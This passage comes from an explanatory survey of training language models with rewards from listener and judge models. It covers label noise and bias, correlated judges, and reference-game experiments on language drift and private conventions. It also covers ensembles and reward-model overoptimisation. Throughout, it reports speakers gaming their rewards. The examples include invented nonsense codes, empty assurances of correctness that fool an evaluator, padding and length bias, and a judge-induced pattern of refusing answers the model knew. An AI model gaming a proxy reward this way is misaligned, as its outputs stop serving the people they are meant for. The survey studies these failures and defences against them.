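The researchers also chose each n using the true reward, which a developer cannot do, so gains in practice would probably be lower. No people took part, and Aouad and colleagues leave a test with human preferences to future work. They also leave open what happens when earlier answers determine which pairs to label next, as in Asghari and colleagues' method, so the tenfold saving reported for that method does not contradict the theorem.

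### Noise and bias

More labels help only if their errors tend to cancel out. Noise is error that varies from one label to the next, while bias is error that repeats. Lambert's rule of thumb that human labels are noisy and model labels are biased relies on this distinction.

If nine people judge the same pair of outputs independently and each has a 70% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 90% of the time. But if a listener model always interprets "biweekly" as twice a week, while the intended readers take it to mean every two weeks, the listener will be wrong however often the developer queries it. The speaker will then learn to use "biweekly" for things that happen twice a week.

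A reward model can average out noise even if each pair has only one label, because it learns from many similar pairs. If people choose the clearer answer 70% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula gives that answer an advantage of log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Noise makes this advantage smaller, but the clearer answer still scores higher. If a judge model chooses the wordier answer 90% of the time, even though people have no such preference, the wordier answer gets an advantage of about 2.2. More labels from the same judge make this estimate more precise but don't correct it.

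Using several models helps less than their number suggests, because they tend to make the same mistakes. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of c, their votes contain roughly as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

independent votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven model families whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2. Their majority was right on 72% of the items, where independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

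More accurate models do not necessarily provide more independent judgements. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 preference pairs. The models were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges built from five smaller open models were equivalent to 3.75 independent judges on the same pairs, although they were right only 63% of the time.

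The accurate judges are clearly the better choice for labelling a random pair, and a single one would do about as well as the nine people in the example above. But training can lead the speaker towards the outputs that the judges misjudge, so a shared error in 8% of cases may do more damage than independent errors in 30%.

Lambert's rule also overrates human labels, because people's errors may not be independent. Kohli estimates that ten human labels on the same items were worth four to six independent ones. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found systematic inconsistencies in human preference data, and *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether changes in labellers' condition as they work could distort their labels in a consistent direction.

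A small set of human labels can correct a model's bias if the developer uses it to measure the bias, but just adding it to the model's labels achieves little. Suppose a judge prefers the longer answer in 80% of pairs and people do so in 60%. Mixing 1,000 human labels with 100,000 from the judge lowers the overall rate only to 79.8%. If the judge also labels the 1,000 pairs that people labelled, the developer can measure the difference of 20 percentage points and subtract it.

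*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to DPO. The method calculates the training loss with the judge's labels, then subtracts the difference between the judge's loss and the human loss on the pairs with both labels. It also reweights these pairs if they come from a different speaker. In experiments on sentiment, summaries and dialogue, the results came close to those of training on human labels alone. The correction relies on the human labels being right, so it cannot remove a bias that people share.

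### From labels to listeners

Aouad and colleagues' theorem is about preference comparisons, and its extension to listener models is only an analogy. The limit σ√(2K) is the easiest part to extend because its proof doesn't use labels, only the distribution of true rewards in the starting model's outputs and the speaker's distance from that model. If "true reward" means how well people understand a message, and if it varies roughly as the theorem assumes, the same limit applies to a speaker trained with a listener.

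The limit set by M, the count of compared responses, has no direct counterpart for a listener model, because a listener does not learn from comparisons. The amount and variety of its human data must limit what it can learn about people, but the theorem does not show how quickly that limit rises with more data.

Two million queries to a fixed listener let a developer optimise much harder, which corresponds to a larger K in the analogy, but they add no information about people and so do not raise M. The same is true of queries to a reward model. The low price of a query therefore helps only while the human data behind the proxy can support further optimisation.

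Unlike most reward models, listeners have a maximum reward. In the reference game, this maximum is zero, reached when the listener is certain of the target. No single message can therefore earn the enormous reward in Kwa and colleagues' example. But exploitation is still possible, because a meaningless message can earn nearly the maximum if the listener is wrongly confident about what it means.

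## Reference games: model listeners compared with human listeners

In a reference game, researchers can give a model listener and a person the same images and message, and count how often each picks the target image. Lazaridou and colleagues made this comparison for more than a dozen speakers. The speaker that succeeded most often with its model listener did no better than chance with people.

### The two-image game

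The images came from Abstract Scenes, a collection of 10,000 clip-art pictures of two children, Mike and Jenny, with about six human captions for each picture. The speaker described one of two images, and the listener had to pick it out. The reward was 1 if the listener chose correctly and −1 if not. Lazaridou and colleagues prepared 1,000 easy pairs of images and 1,000 difficult pairs, in which the two images were more alike.

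The first test measured how well people could do. When one person sent another a randomly chosen human caption of the target, the second person found the target in 81% of the difficult games. When the sender could see both images and choose the most helpful caption, success rose to 97%. These figures come from only 50 games each, but they suggest that the captions contained enough information for nearly perfect play.

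One speaker knew no English and learned only from the listener's reward. It could send ten symbols from a set of 100, and since none of them had a meaning at the start, it had to invent a code. Another speaker, a captioning model, learned from human captions and received no reward from a listener. It never saw the other image.

The remaining speakers combined both sources. Some started as the captioning model and were then fine-tuned in full on the listener's reward, with or without a KL penalty. Others learned captioning and the game at the same time. The rest, called rerankers, kept the captioning model unchanged and learned to choose among its captions.

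Each speaker played with a joint listener, trained alongside it, and with human annotators, who made 400 judgements per speaker. Nearly all the speakers were also tested with the fixed listener, trained beforehand on human captions. The annotators saw messages from several similar speakers in a mixed order, so that they could not get used to one speaker's habits. With 400 judgements, a success rate near 0.8 has a margin of error of about four percentage points. The table gives the success rates on the difficult pairs.

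| Speaker | Joint listener | Fixed listener | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented code | 0.98 | – | 0.50 |
| Fine-tuning without a KL penalty | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Fine-tuning with a KL penalty | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Captioning and game learned together | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Captioning only | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Product-of-experts reranking | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Noisy-channel reranking | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

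A developer who trusted the joint listener would choose the invented code, which people could not understand at all. Every speaker whose captioning model changed in response to the joint listener's reward also did worse with people than the plain captioning model. The fine-tuned speakers may have done worse partly because they saw only the target image when they wrote, so the other image could influence them only through the reward.

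Success rates understate the differences between speakers, because a guess succeeds half the time. If people guess whenever a message doesn't identify the target, a success rate of p means that the message identified it in a fraction 2p − 1 of the games. Under this assumption, messages from the captioning model identified the target in 56% of games, those from the noisy-channel reranker in 72%, and those from the speaker fine-tuned without a KL penalty in 24%.

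### Choosing among captions

A reranking speaker samples 20 captions of the target from the captioning model. A small additional network, the reranker, then compares the captions with both images and picks one to send. Training on the listener's reward updates only the reranker.

The noisy-channel reranker gives each caption s the score

score(s) = P(target | s, both images) × P(s | target image).

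The first factor is the speaker's estimate of how likely a listener is to choose the target after reading s. The speaker has to learn this estimate from rewards because it has no access to the listener's internals. The second factor is the captioning model's probability for s, which is higher for ordinary descriptions.

Suppose that Jenny is sitting in both images but wears a yellow hat only in the target. The captioning model gives "Jenny is sitting" a probability of 0.6 and "Jenny has a yellow hat" a probability of 0.4, and the speaker expects the listener to succeed with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9. Multiplying the two probabilities for each caption gives scores of 0.30 and 0.36, so the speaker now favours the hat caption. The Rational Speech Acts formula gives the same result if α is 1 and the cost of a caption is −log P(s | target image). However, that cognitive account assumes a given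 listener, while this speaker has to learn what its listener is like.

The other reranker, a product of experts, learns to score directly how well a caption suits the pair of images, rather than predicting the listener's choice. It can multiply that score by the caption's probability, but the version in the table uses the score alone.

Reranking protects the speaker's language because training changes only how the speaker selects among 20 candidate captions, which come from a fixed captioning model. If that model generates a nonsense caption once in 1,000 attempts, the speaker can select it in at most about one game in 50, however high its reward. Because selection can make any caption at most 20 times as likely, the KL divergence from the captioning model cannot exceed log 20, or about 3.

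The disadvantage is that the speaker can't send a helpful caption unless the model generates it. The captioning model in this study had learned from the same kind of picture, so its 20 captions usually included a relevant one. Lazaridou and colleagues expect poor results with a more general language model such as GPT-2, because its outputs may not fit the situation.

### Structural, semantic and pragmatic drift

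Lazaridou and colleagues distinguish three kinds of language drift. One is structural drift, a loss of fluency or grammar. For example, the speaker fine-tuned without a KL penalty wrote "it is camping camping" and kept repeating the last word. They measured this drift by the log probability that a separate language model assigned to the messages, which averaged −8.6 for the captioning model, −442 after fine-tuning without the penalty and −11.8 after fine-tuning with it.

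Semantic drift means that a message no longer fits the target when its words have their usual meanings. For example, the product-of-experts reranker sometimes used "tree" for the ground and wrote "the tent is in the tree". Lazaridou and colleagues measured drift by using a model that also saw the target image to score how well each message fitted it, and by counting the words that the message shared with human captions. A reranker can drift because captioning models make mistakes, and if a false caption leads the listener to the right image, the reranker learns to pick that caption.

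Pragmatic drift is a difference between the interpretation a speaker relies on and the one a person would give. It can affect a sentence that is grammatical and true, so reading the text alone may not reveal it. Lazaridou and colleagues estimated it by subtracting people's success rate from the joint listener's. For the speaker that learned captioning and the game together, the difference was 23 percentage points.

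This difference probably understates the drift, because the joint listener was worse than people at ordinary English. With randomly chosen human captions, it found the target in 74% of the difficult games, while people found it in 81%. A speaker with no private code might therefore show a difference of about −7 points, so a difference of zero can already be a sign of drift.

Researchers also use the term "language drift" for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) prove that a reward for correct final answers allows the reasoning to move arbitrarily far from human language, because the reward doesn't depend on how the reasoning is worded. This resembles a reference game in which the listener is trained together with the speaker, since the same model writes and uses the reasoning and learns throughout.

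### A true sentence with a private meaning

To study pragmatic drift separately, Lazaridou and colleagues gave the product-of-experts reranker human captions of the target to choose from, so every message was fluent and true, and the only possible error was in the choice of caption. They varied how many parts of the speaker and the joint listener learned from the games.

When the reranker was the only part of the speaker that learned, the joint listener succeeded in 88% of games and people in 92%. When the speaker's image-processing network also learned, the success rates were 92% and 90%. When the image-processing networks of both speaker and listener learned, the joint listener reached 96% and people fell to 88%. If each version had 400 human judgements, the four-point fall is borderline statistically significant. The joint listener's move from 4 points below people to 8 points above them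 is more convincing.

In one game, the speaker sent "Mike has a hat", which was true of both images. People could only guess, but the joint listener picked the target. Lazaridou and colleagues concluded that the speaker and listener had developed a private convention that gave the sentence an extra meaning. It might have meant that Mike's hat was yellow or that the target image was darker, but they did not determine which.

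Such an agreement can develop by accident. Suppose the speaker happens to send "Mike has a hat" slightly more often when the target is the darker image. The listener learns from the correct answer after each game, so it starts to choose the darker image when it receives that sentence. The speaker then earns more reward for using the sentence this way, so it does so more often, which makes the pattern easier for the listener to learn. This mutual adjustment is called co-adaptation. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020) describes a simpler case from a toy game, in which the receiver correctly reconstructed some objects from incorrect messages.

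People also form such agreements. Two colleagues may call one of several printers "the slow one", and a newcomer won't know which they mean. The joint listener is like the colleague, and everyone who later uses the speaker is like the newcomer.

A KL penalty gives little protection here because "Mike has a hat" is an ordinary caption. A truth check would not help either. A human labeller could notice the problem only by looking at both images.

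### What changes when the listener is frozen

A fixed listener can't take part in a private agreement, because its interpretation of a sentence never changes. For the nine speakers that wrote their own English and played with all three kinds of listener, the fixed listener's success rate differed from people's by about 2 percentage points on average, compared with 11 for the joint listener. Lazaridou and colleagues also found that the fixed listener's results were a statistically significant predictor of people's.

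However, none of these speakers had trained with the fixed listener. Lazaridou and colleagues then retrained four of them, using the fixed listener to provide the reward.

| Speaker | Fixed listener, before and after | People, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with a KL penalty | 0.77 → 0.81 | 0.69 → 0.75 |
| Captioning and game learned together | 0.71 → 0.80 | 0.71 → 0.68 |
| Product-of-experts reranking | 0.81 → 0.93 | 0.81 → 0.86 |
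| Noisy-channel reranking | 0.84 → 0.88 | 0.86 → 0.87 |

After retraining with the fixed listener as the reward, that listener's success rate was on average 7 points higher than after training with a joint listener. People's success rate was only 2 points higher, and the individual changes among people are small enough that chance could explain them. The gap is clearest for the product-of-experts reranker. The fixed listener and people had the same success rate with it before retraining, but afterward the listener's was 7 points higher. The fixed listener was therefore more reliable as a test than as a reward.

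The fine-tuned speaker improved from 0.69 to 0.75, still below the 0.78 that the captioning model reached without any listener. In this study, using a listener's reward produced better results than plain captioning only when the speaker was a reranker.

A frozen listener can't adapt to the speaker, but the speaker can still adapt to the listener's mistakes, as it did with Wang and colleagues' overconfident listener. Wright and Suhr observed a milder case with a modern vision-language model. After training with a frozen listener, one of their speakers put double spaces in 53% of its descriptions. They suspect that the extra spaces gave the listener more chances to find the target. Human listeners heard the descriptions through a speech synthesiser, and the spaces sometimes split words and disrupted the speech.

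Fine-tuning with a frozen listener can produce messages that help people. *Cross-Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning* (Dessì, Bevilacqua and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned a captioning model based on GPT-2, using CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image, as the listener. People then found the target among ten similar images 36.2% of the time with the original model's captions, 47.6% with the fine-tuned model's, and 42.8% with human-written ones. However, the human-written captions came from web pages and often made little sense without the page around them.

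Two differences may explain why fine-tuning worked better here than in the earlier study. CLIP had learned from 400 million pairs of images and texts, whereas Lazaridou and colleagues trained on about 8,000 pictures. The original captioning model also had more room to improve, because it had learned the vague style of web captions. Dessì and colleagues suggest alternating between several listeners during training, so that the speaker is less likely to adapt to one listener's quirks.

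### A listener that answers questions

A listener can also answer questions instead of choosing an image. In *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards*, Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues (2025) had a speaker read a passage and write a summary. A frozen listener then answered a question about the passage using only the summary. The reward, from 0 to 1, was the overlap between the listener's answer and the correct one. They wanted to find out whether communicating successfully could help a model learn grammar, as it may help children.

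In a first test, Stöpler and colleagues scrambled the words of a passage or deleted parts of it, and the listener's answers became gradually worse. Removing all the stop words, such as "the" and "of", made the answers only slightly worse. The reward therefore depended somewhat on grammar, which gave some reason for optimism, but a speaker could leave out many small words without losing much reward.

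Stöpler and colleagues first trained a speaker almost from scratch, but the reward did not rise in any of four runs, and the summaries soon turned into nonsense. They then started from T5-small, an existing 60-million-parameter language model. Its reward rose during training, but its summaries grew from about 50% of the passage's length to more than 70%. Copying more of the passage is an easy way to include the answer to an unknown question.

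To discourage copying, they subtracted a penalty for length:

score = (1 − λ) × reward − λ × (length of summary / length of passage).

The weight λ sets how much brevity counts. In a hypothetical example, a summary half as long as the passage earns a reward of 0.6, and a fragment 5% as long earns 0.15. With λ = 0.1, the summary scores 0.49 and the fragment 0.13. With λ = 0.5, both score 0.05, so the speaker has no incentive to produce the summary over the fragment.

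In the experiment, the reward fell below its starting value at λ = 0.5 and above, and the summaries used fewer function words. One summary of a passage about the Moon landings consisted of "(31 mi) above the Moon." A penalty based on how improbable the text was under the listener model, instead of on its length, largely avoided this style.

The speaker's grammar did not improve under any of these conditions. Stöpler and colleagues counted grammatical errors in the summaries and tested whether the speaker gave grammatical sentences a higher probability than ungrammatical ones. The speaker was close to chance on the second test even before training. The experiment was also small, with 240 training steps and about 540,000 tokens of text, so it doesn't rule out a benefit from longer training or a stronger model. The results suggest that a speaker can satisfy this kind of listener without learning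 better grammar.

*CapRL* (Xing, Dong and colleagues, 2025) obtained better results with a similar reward on a larger scale. A speaker with 3 billion parameters wrote captions for about 75,000 images, and a language model that could not see the images answered multiple-choice questions from the captions. When a text-only model answered benchmark questions from the speaker's captions, its average score rose from 39.9% to 48.3%, the same as with captions from a 72-billion-parameter model.

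They also trained speakers with two judge models in place of the listener. One judge favoured short captions, and its speaker's output eventually shrank to ":description". The other favoured long captions, and its speaker added irrelevant passages. The two speakers scored 38.4% and 42.5% on the benchmark. This is good evidence that questions with known answers are harder to exploit than a judge model's overall rating of quality. But the model that answered the benchmark questions was a fine-tuned version of the one that had supplied the reward, so the comparison favoured the speaker trained with the listener. The comparison also did not measure whether people found the captions clearer. A listener that answers questions may still reward excessive detail, and *CapRL++* (2026) adds a reward for appropriate length.

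### What games with one right answer can measure

Researchers score a reference game by counting correct choices, so no one has to judge whether a message was good. This scoring revealed the private meaning of "Mike has a hat", since people and the joint listener read the same true sentence, but only the listener could use it to choose correctly. The experiment is strong evidence that people may not understand a message that a listener model uses successfully, even when the language looks normal.

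The size of the difference is much harder to apply to current language models. Lazaridou and colleagues' captioning model was a small network of an older type with a vocabulary of 2,685 words, and the pictures all showed the same two children. A modern model starts with a much better command of English, so it may have less need to invent a code, but it may also be better at finding a listener's weaknesses. The small vocabulary and simple scenes could make drift easier or harder to produce than in ordinary use.

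A game with only two images also hides some failures, because the listener can succeed with a message that rules out just one of them. Someone looking for a person in a crowd needs far more detail. Dessì and colleagues' game with ten similar images was harder, and people failed more than half the time with every kind of caption.

The reward depends on the listener's answer, not on whether the message is true. In one of Dessì and colleagues' games, the fine-tuned model described a cartoon avatar as a bird with a pink nose. The avatar was not a bird, but the pink nose led the human listener to the right image. Stöpler and colleagues' speaker earned a reward of 0.62 for a summary stating that the flags from Apollo 11 were still standing on the Moon, although according to the passage the flag had blown over.

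## How a speaker exploits an overconfident listener, and what ensembles change

A frozen listener can't learn a private code with the speaker, but it still responds to every message, including messages unlike any in its training data. If it responds to those with high confidence, the speaker can get rewarded for nonsense. Wang and colleagues produced this failure in a small experiment, traced it to the listener's confidence, and reduced it by training the speaker with many listeners at once.

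### Fifteen tokens or 51,000

The experiment used ShapeWorld, a program that generates pictures of coloured shapes with captions such as "blue circle". Each game had a target and two other images, so a random guess is right a third of the time. Wang and colleagues trained several listeners on separate sets of games and froze them. They used some to train speakers and kept the others for testing. Every listener reached at least 92% accuracy on new games with the program's own captions.

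One kind of speaker could use only the 15 tokens (words or pieces of words) that occur in the captions. The other could use all of the roughly 51,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, because the researchers hoped to apply the method to full language models later. The large-vocabulary listeners were trained on the same kind of captions, which contain only a tiny part of that vocabulary. A message could contain up to ten tokens, and the speakers started without any knowledge of English. The table gives averages over ten runs.

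| Speaker's vocabulary | Training listener, old games | Training listener, new games | Held-out listener, new games | Tokens that occur in captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 tokens | 99% | 90% | 80% | 100% |
| About 51,000 tokens | 98% | 94% | 36% | 1% |

The large-vocabulary speaker reached 94% accuracy on new examples, the usual test in machine learning, and did better than the small-vocabulary speaker. But its accuracy fell almost to chance when the researchers changed the listener, a failure that testing on new examples had not revealed. The small-vocabulary speaker also lost ten percentage points with a new listener, although it had no strange words to use, so it too had partly adapted to its training listener.

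### Why nonsense earned a reward

The listener learns to interpret only the tokens in its training captions. The numbers that represent the other 50,000 or so tokens presumably stay close to their random starting values. The listener still turns any message into three probabilities that add up to one, so it can indicate uncertainty only by giving the images similar scores. Training did little to teach it to do this, because the training captions came with a correct answer. An unfamiliar string can therefore give one image a much higher score than the others by accident.

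During training, the speaker then finds these accidents. Wang and colleagues used an approximation to calculate how changing a token would alter the listener's probabilities, so the speaker can move directly towards tokens that raise the target's probability. Most possible messages are strange. The small vocabulary allows about 6 × 10¹¹ ten-token messages, and the large one about 10⁴⁷. A speaker that picks tokens at random from the large vocabulary chooses a caption token about three times in 10,000.

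Which of a listener's errors a speaker exploits depends on how often the speaker already produces the bad output as well as how often the listener accepts it. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained speakers on mathematics problems using only a judge model for reward, and tried to predict which of the judge's errors each speaker would exploit first. They multiplied the rate at which the speaker already produced each type of bad output by the rate at which the judge accepted it. The highest product identified the first exploited error in all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, while the judge's acceptance rate alone identified it in six. They had to fine-tune the speaker to produce the bad outputs, because it hardly ever produced them unprompted.

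By the same reasoning, nonsense had a large initial advantage in the ShapeWorld games, because an untrained speaker produces little else. A speaker that begins as a fluent language model rarely writes random tokens, so its listener's mistakes about ordinary sentences are probably the greater danger.

To test whether overconfidence was the cause, Wang and colleagues measured the entropy of the listener's probabilities,

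H = −Σ p log p,

where the sum runs over the three images. Entropy is zero when the listener is certain and log 3, or about 1.10, when it considers all three equally likely. Probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.11. A well-calibrated listener should have low entropy for real captions and an entropy near the maximum for nonsense. The single listener had very low entropy for both.

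This result supports their explanation, but it doesn't show how often a listener is overconfident in general, because the nonsense came from speakers that had learned to make such a listener confident. Randomly chosen strings might have had less effect.

### Thirty listeners instead of one

Separately trained listeners should agree about real captions and disagree about nonsense. Suppose a speaker sends "lamp lamp Tuesday" to three listeners, which respond with these invented probabilities:

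| Listener | Target | Second image | Third image |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.90 |
| Average | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.31 |

With listener A alone, the speaker's loss for the nonsense is −log 0.98, or 0.02. This is lower than the 0.09 for "the red circle" in the opening example, so training favours the nonsense. With the average of all three listeners, the loss for the nonsense rises to 1.07, about the same as for a guess. The loss for "the red circle" stays at 0.09 if all three listeners give the target a probability of 0.91, so the speaker now does better with the real description.

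Wang and colleagues trained speakers on the average of 10, 20 and 30 listeners, each with a different random initialization and different games. The gap in accuracy between training and held-out listeners narrowed as the ensemble grew. With 30 listeners, 48% of the speaker's tokens occurred in the captions, compared with 1% for a single listener.

They also tried dropout, which needs only one listener. It randomly switches off some of the network's units, here 10%, on each pass and averages the answers over several passes. Dropout did not help, even with 30 passes or higher dropout rates. The listener remained confident about nonsense, and the speaker still failed with held-out listeners, probably because every pass uses the same learned weights, so the answers to an unfamiliar token stay similar.

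An ensemble makes exploitation harder but not impossible. If each of 30 listeners responded to a strange string by confidently picking one of three images at random, independently of the others, the probability that all 30 would pick the target is (1/3)³⁰, or about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵. Among 10⁴⁷ possible messages, on the order of 10³² would still succeed with every listener. The ensemble works to the extent that training finds a real description before it finds one of these strings.

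The speaker's language improved only partly. About half its tokens still came from outside the captions, and it often repeated the relevant ones. Every word of "red green shape" also counts as relevant, whether or not the phrase fits the target. Wang and colleagues compared the messages with correct captions using word embeddings, which place words with similar meanings close together. The average distance fell from 13.0 to 10.4 when they added up the embeddings of all the words in a message, but only from 8.7 to 8.5 when they used just the first word.

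The experiment is strong evidence that an overconfident listener can ruin a speaker's language. Because no people took part, and the held-out listeners were networks of the same design trained on the same kind of captions, it is much weaker evidence that people would understand a speaker trained with an ensemble.

### Fitting a speaker to one listener on purpose

Singh, Saxe and colleagues (2022), in *Know your audience*, deliberately trained speakers to exploit the difference between two listeners, a method they call listener subtraction. They took the idea from Dixit, a party game in which a player earns points if some of the others, but not all, guess the right picture. Each listener scored 1 for a correct choice and 0 for a wrong one, and the speaker's reward was the first listener's score minus the second's. The speaker therefore earned a point only if the first listener found the target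 and the second did not.

Both listeners were frozen copies of the same image-and-text model, but the second saw altered images. When the second listener saw only the top-right quarter of each image, the speaker learned to describe objects in the bottom left. When it saw blurred images, the speaker mostly stopped naming colours but still named the object. When it saw black-and-white images, the speaker named colours and stopped naming objects.

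In the last version, the speaker made its descriptions worse for both listeners because its reward depended only on the difference between the two. On ordinary photographs, the share of captions with a colour word rose from 3% to 99%, and a caption about a cyclist with a new bike became "a red and white". The first listener's accuracy was now about 16 percentage points higher than the second's, but both found the target far less often than before training.

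A speaker trained to help just one listener did not start relying on colour words for the photographs, so the habit came from the comparison between the two listeners. The habit also carried over when a speaker trained on coloured pictures of clothes described photographs. It used many colour words but overused "red", sometimes for things that were not red.

The captions remained fairly fluent, probably because Singh and colleagues froze the language model and trained only a small layer that connects it to the images. Freezing the model did not stop the speaker from fitting its content to one listener. The researchers did not test the captions on people.

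They suggest the method could also reveal a model's biases. A developer could train a speaker to succeed with the listener used for training and fail with a held-out one, then read its messages. Those messages would show where the two listeners differ, though someone would still have to judge which listener was right.

### Combining several reward models

The same remedy exists for preference labels. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same labels with different random seeds and compared three ways of combining their scores. One was the mean and another was the lowest score. The third subtracted a penalty for disagreement:

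combined score = mean − λ × variance.

In a simple mean of reward model scores, one model's very high score can outweigh four sensible ones. Averaging listeners largely avoids this problem because each of 30 listeners can add at most 1/30 to the average probability. The following example uses invented scores and λ = 0.5.

| Output | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
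| A good answer | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| A poor answer that one model overrates | 1, 1, 1, 1, 9 | 2.6 | 1 | −2.5 |

The mean favours the poor answer, while the other two methods favour the good one.

Coste and colleagues tested the three methods in a version of Gao and colleagues' experiment, with a larger reward model in place of human judgement. In some runs they reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. With best-of-n sampling, the ensembles improved the final result over a single reward model by about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. The true reward never fell with the lowest score or the variance penalty, even at n = 12,500, but it eventually fell with the mean when the labels were noisy.

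The decline was harder to prevent with reinforcement learning, where the two cautious methods also needed a small KL penalty (a weight of 0.01). A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which also removed much of the improvement. Most of the benefit of using an ensemble came from the first four or five reward models.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion with real human labels. They suspected that reward models built on the same pretrained language model would make similar mistakes, so they pretrained five language models from scratch, differing only in random seed, and made five reward models from each.

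These reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary preference pairs, but their scores differed on the outputs that optimisation favours. Given 16 outputs, two models with different pretraining gave their highest scores to different ones more than half the time. Ensembles whose members had different pretraining also worked better than ensembles whose members shared it. In one test with summaries, a larger reward model scored the optimised output above the original speaker's 85.3% of the time when the output was optimised against a single reward model, 87.3% with a shared-pretraining ensemble, and 90% with a separately pretrained ensemble. The better ensemble is expensive because the developer has to pretrain each member separately.

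### Errors that every member shares

Even the more varied ensembles rewarded the same flaws. After Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant with one, about half of its answers were lists, compared with 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. Summaries became twice as long and copied more of the source text. When the reward was for factual accuracy, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong.

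In the human data, preferred summaries were only slightly longer than rejected ones. Each reward model learned this slight preference for length and applied it to much longer summaries, where the data gave no evidence for it. The models all erred in the same direction, so their agreement made their scores look certain.

The errors in the two experiments come from different sources. The ShapeWorld listeners probably disagreed about nonsense because their responses depended on their random starting values. Averaging cancels much of that kind of error, but not an error that every member of the ensemble has learned from the same data.

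Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that a developer can't detect such an error from the scores alone. Suppose five judges all give an answer 8 points. The answer may deserve 8, or it may deserve 3 and all five judges may overrate it by 5. The judges agree completely in both cases, so a penalty for disagreement wouldn't lower the overrated answer's score. To tell the cases apart, a developer needs evidence from outside the ensemble or an additional assumption about the errors.

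Adding members to the ensemble does not solve this problem. At the average correlation Kohli measured between judge models, any number of judges would be worth at most 2.6 independent votes. Using models from different companies helped little, since the three pairs with the most similar errors all came from different companies. Weighting votes by each judge's accuracy barely improved the result.

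Recent training experiments show the same limit. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a speaker on school mathematics problems, basing its reward on the probability that an evaluator model would answer yes to "Is the answer correct?" Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly the same as when training used known answers. With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, because the speaker had learned to write empty assurances that its answer was the only logical conclusion. Averaging four evaluators from different model families smoothed the reward but did not prevent the collapse.

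A shared error can also be hard to notice. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained speakers to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". A correct answer was supposed to earn 1 point, "I don't know" half a point and a wrong answer nothing, but a judge model graded the answers without access to the correct ones. Yue and Vance set a high threshold for accepting an answer so that the speaker would learn to admit ignorance. The judge then rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states, such as the Roman Empire.

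After training, one speaker refused to name 98% of the former capitals it had named correctly before. Training had not erased the knowledge, since the speaker gave the right answer for 94% of the refused capitals when Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know". A majority vote of five judges did not solve the problem. The two speakers trained with it refused 85% and 95% of the capitals they had named correctly before, and the judges tended to reject the same correct answers.

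Overall accuracy and the total number of refusals looked normal because the speaker refused less often on other subjects. By contrast, when a judge wrongly accepted a single answer, the speaker usually repeated the error only on that question. In an ensemble, the errors that matter most are therefore those the judges share about a whole type of message, because the speaker can exploit them in cases it has never seen.

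### Choosing a held-out listener

Testing with a held-out model reveals errors that the training model makes and the held-out model does not. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), for example, speakers trained with small judge models eventually earned very high scores from those judges. A much larger judge, not used in training, gave very low scores to the speakers whose small judges answered without reasoning first. Speakers trained with judges that reasoned first did better, but their scores from the larger judge also declined as training continued.

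The held-out model should differ from the training model in its data as well as its random seed. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their speakers with a large reward model trained on the same preference data, and with a general language model that was not. The evaluation with the general model showed more exploitation. The held-out listeners in the ShapeWorld experiment were closer to the large reward model. They could detect strings that suited only one network, but they would probably have missed a mistake that all listeners learn from the same captions.

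Showing the evaluator a small share of the true answers during training may help more than adding models. Rentschler and Roberts repeated their long training run but gave the evaluator the true answer to some of the problems. Accuracy stayed stable when they did this for 10% of the problems and fell only slightly at 1%.

In a reference game the correct image is always known, but the speaker still learned nonsense, because knowing the image only lets us check the listener's choice, not the meaning of the message. The nearest equivalent for a listener model would be to have people interpret a small share of the messages during training. If 1% were enough there too, two million messages would require 20,000 human responses, which would cost about $20,000 at $1 each.

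## Language models trained on a listener's reaction and tested on people

In 2024, researchers trained language models to answer questions and solve mathematics problems using rewards based on a listener model's reaction, then had people read the outputs. In three such experiments, the training also benefited human readers. The models are now several generations old, but these remain the most direct tests of whether a listener model can replace a human reader. In all three, the reward depended on both the listener's reaction and whether the trained model's answer was correct.

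### Trivia answers and a listener that goes by tone

Language models often give wrong answers as confidently as right ones. This confidence may be explicit ("I'm 90% sure") or implied by an authoritative tone, extra details or an invented memory. *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) trained models to sound confident only when they are likely to be right.

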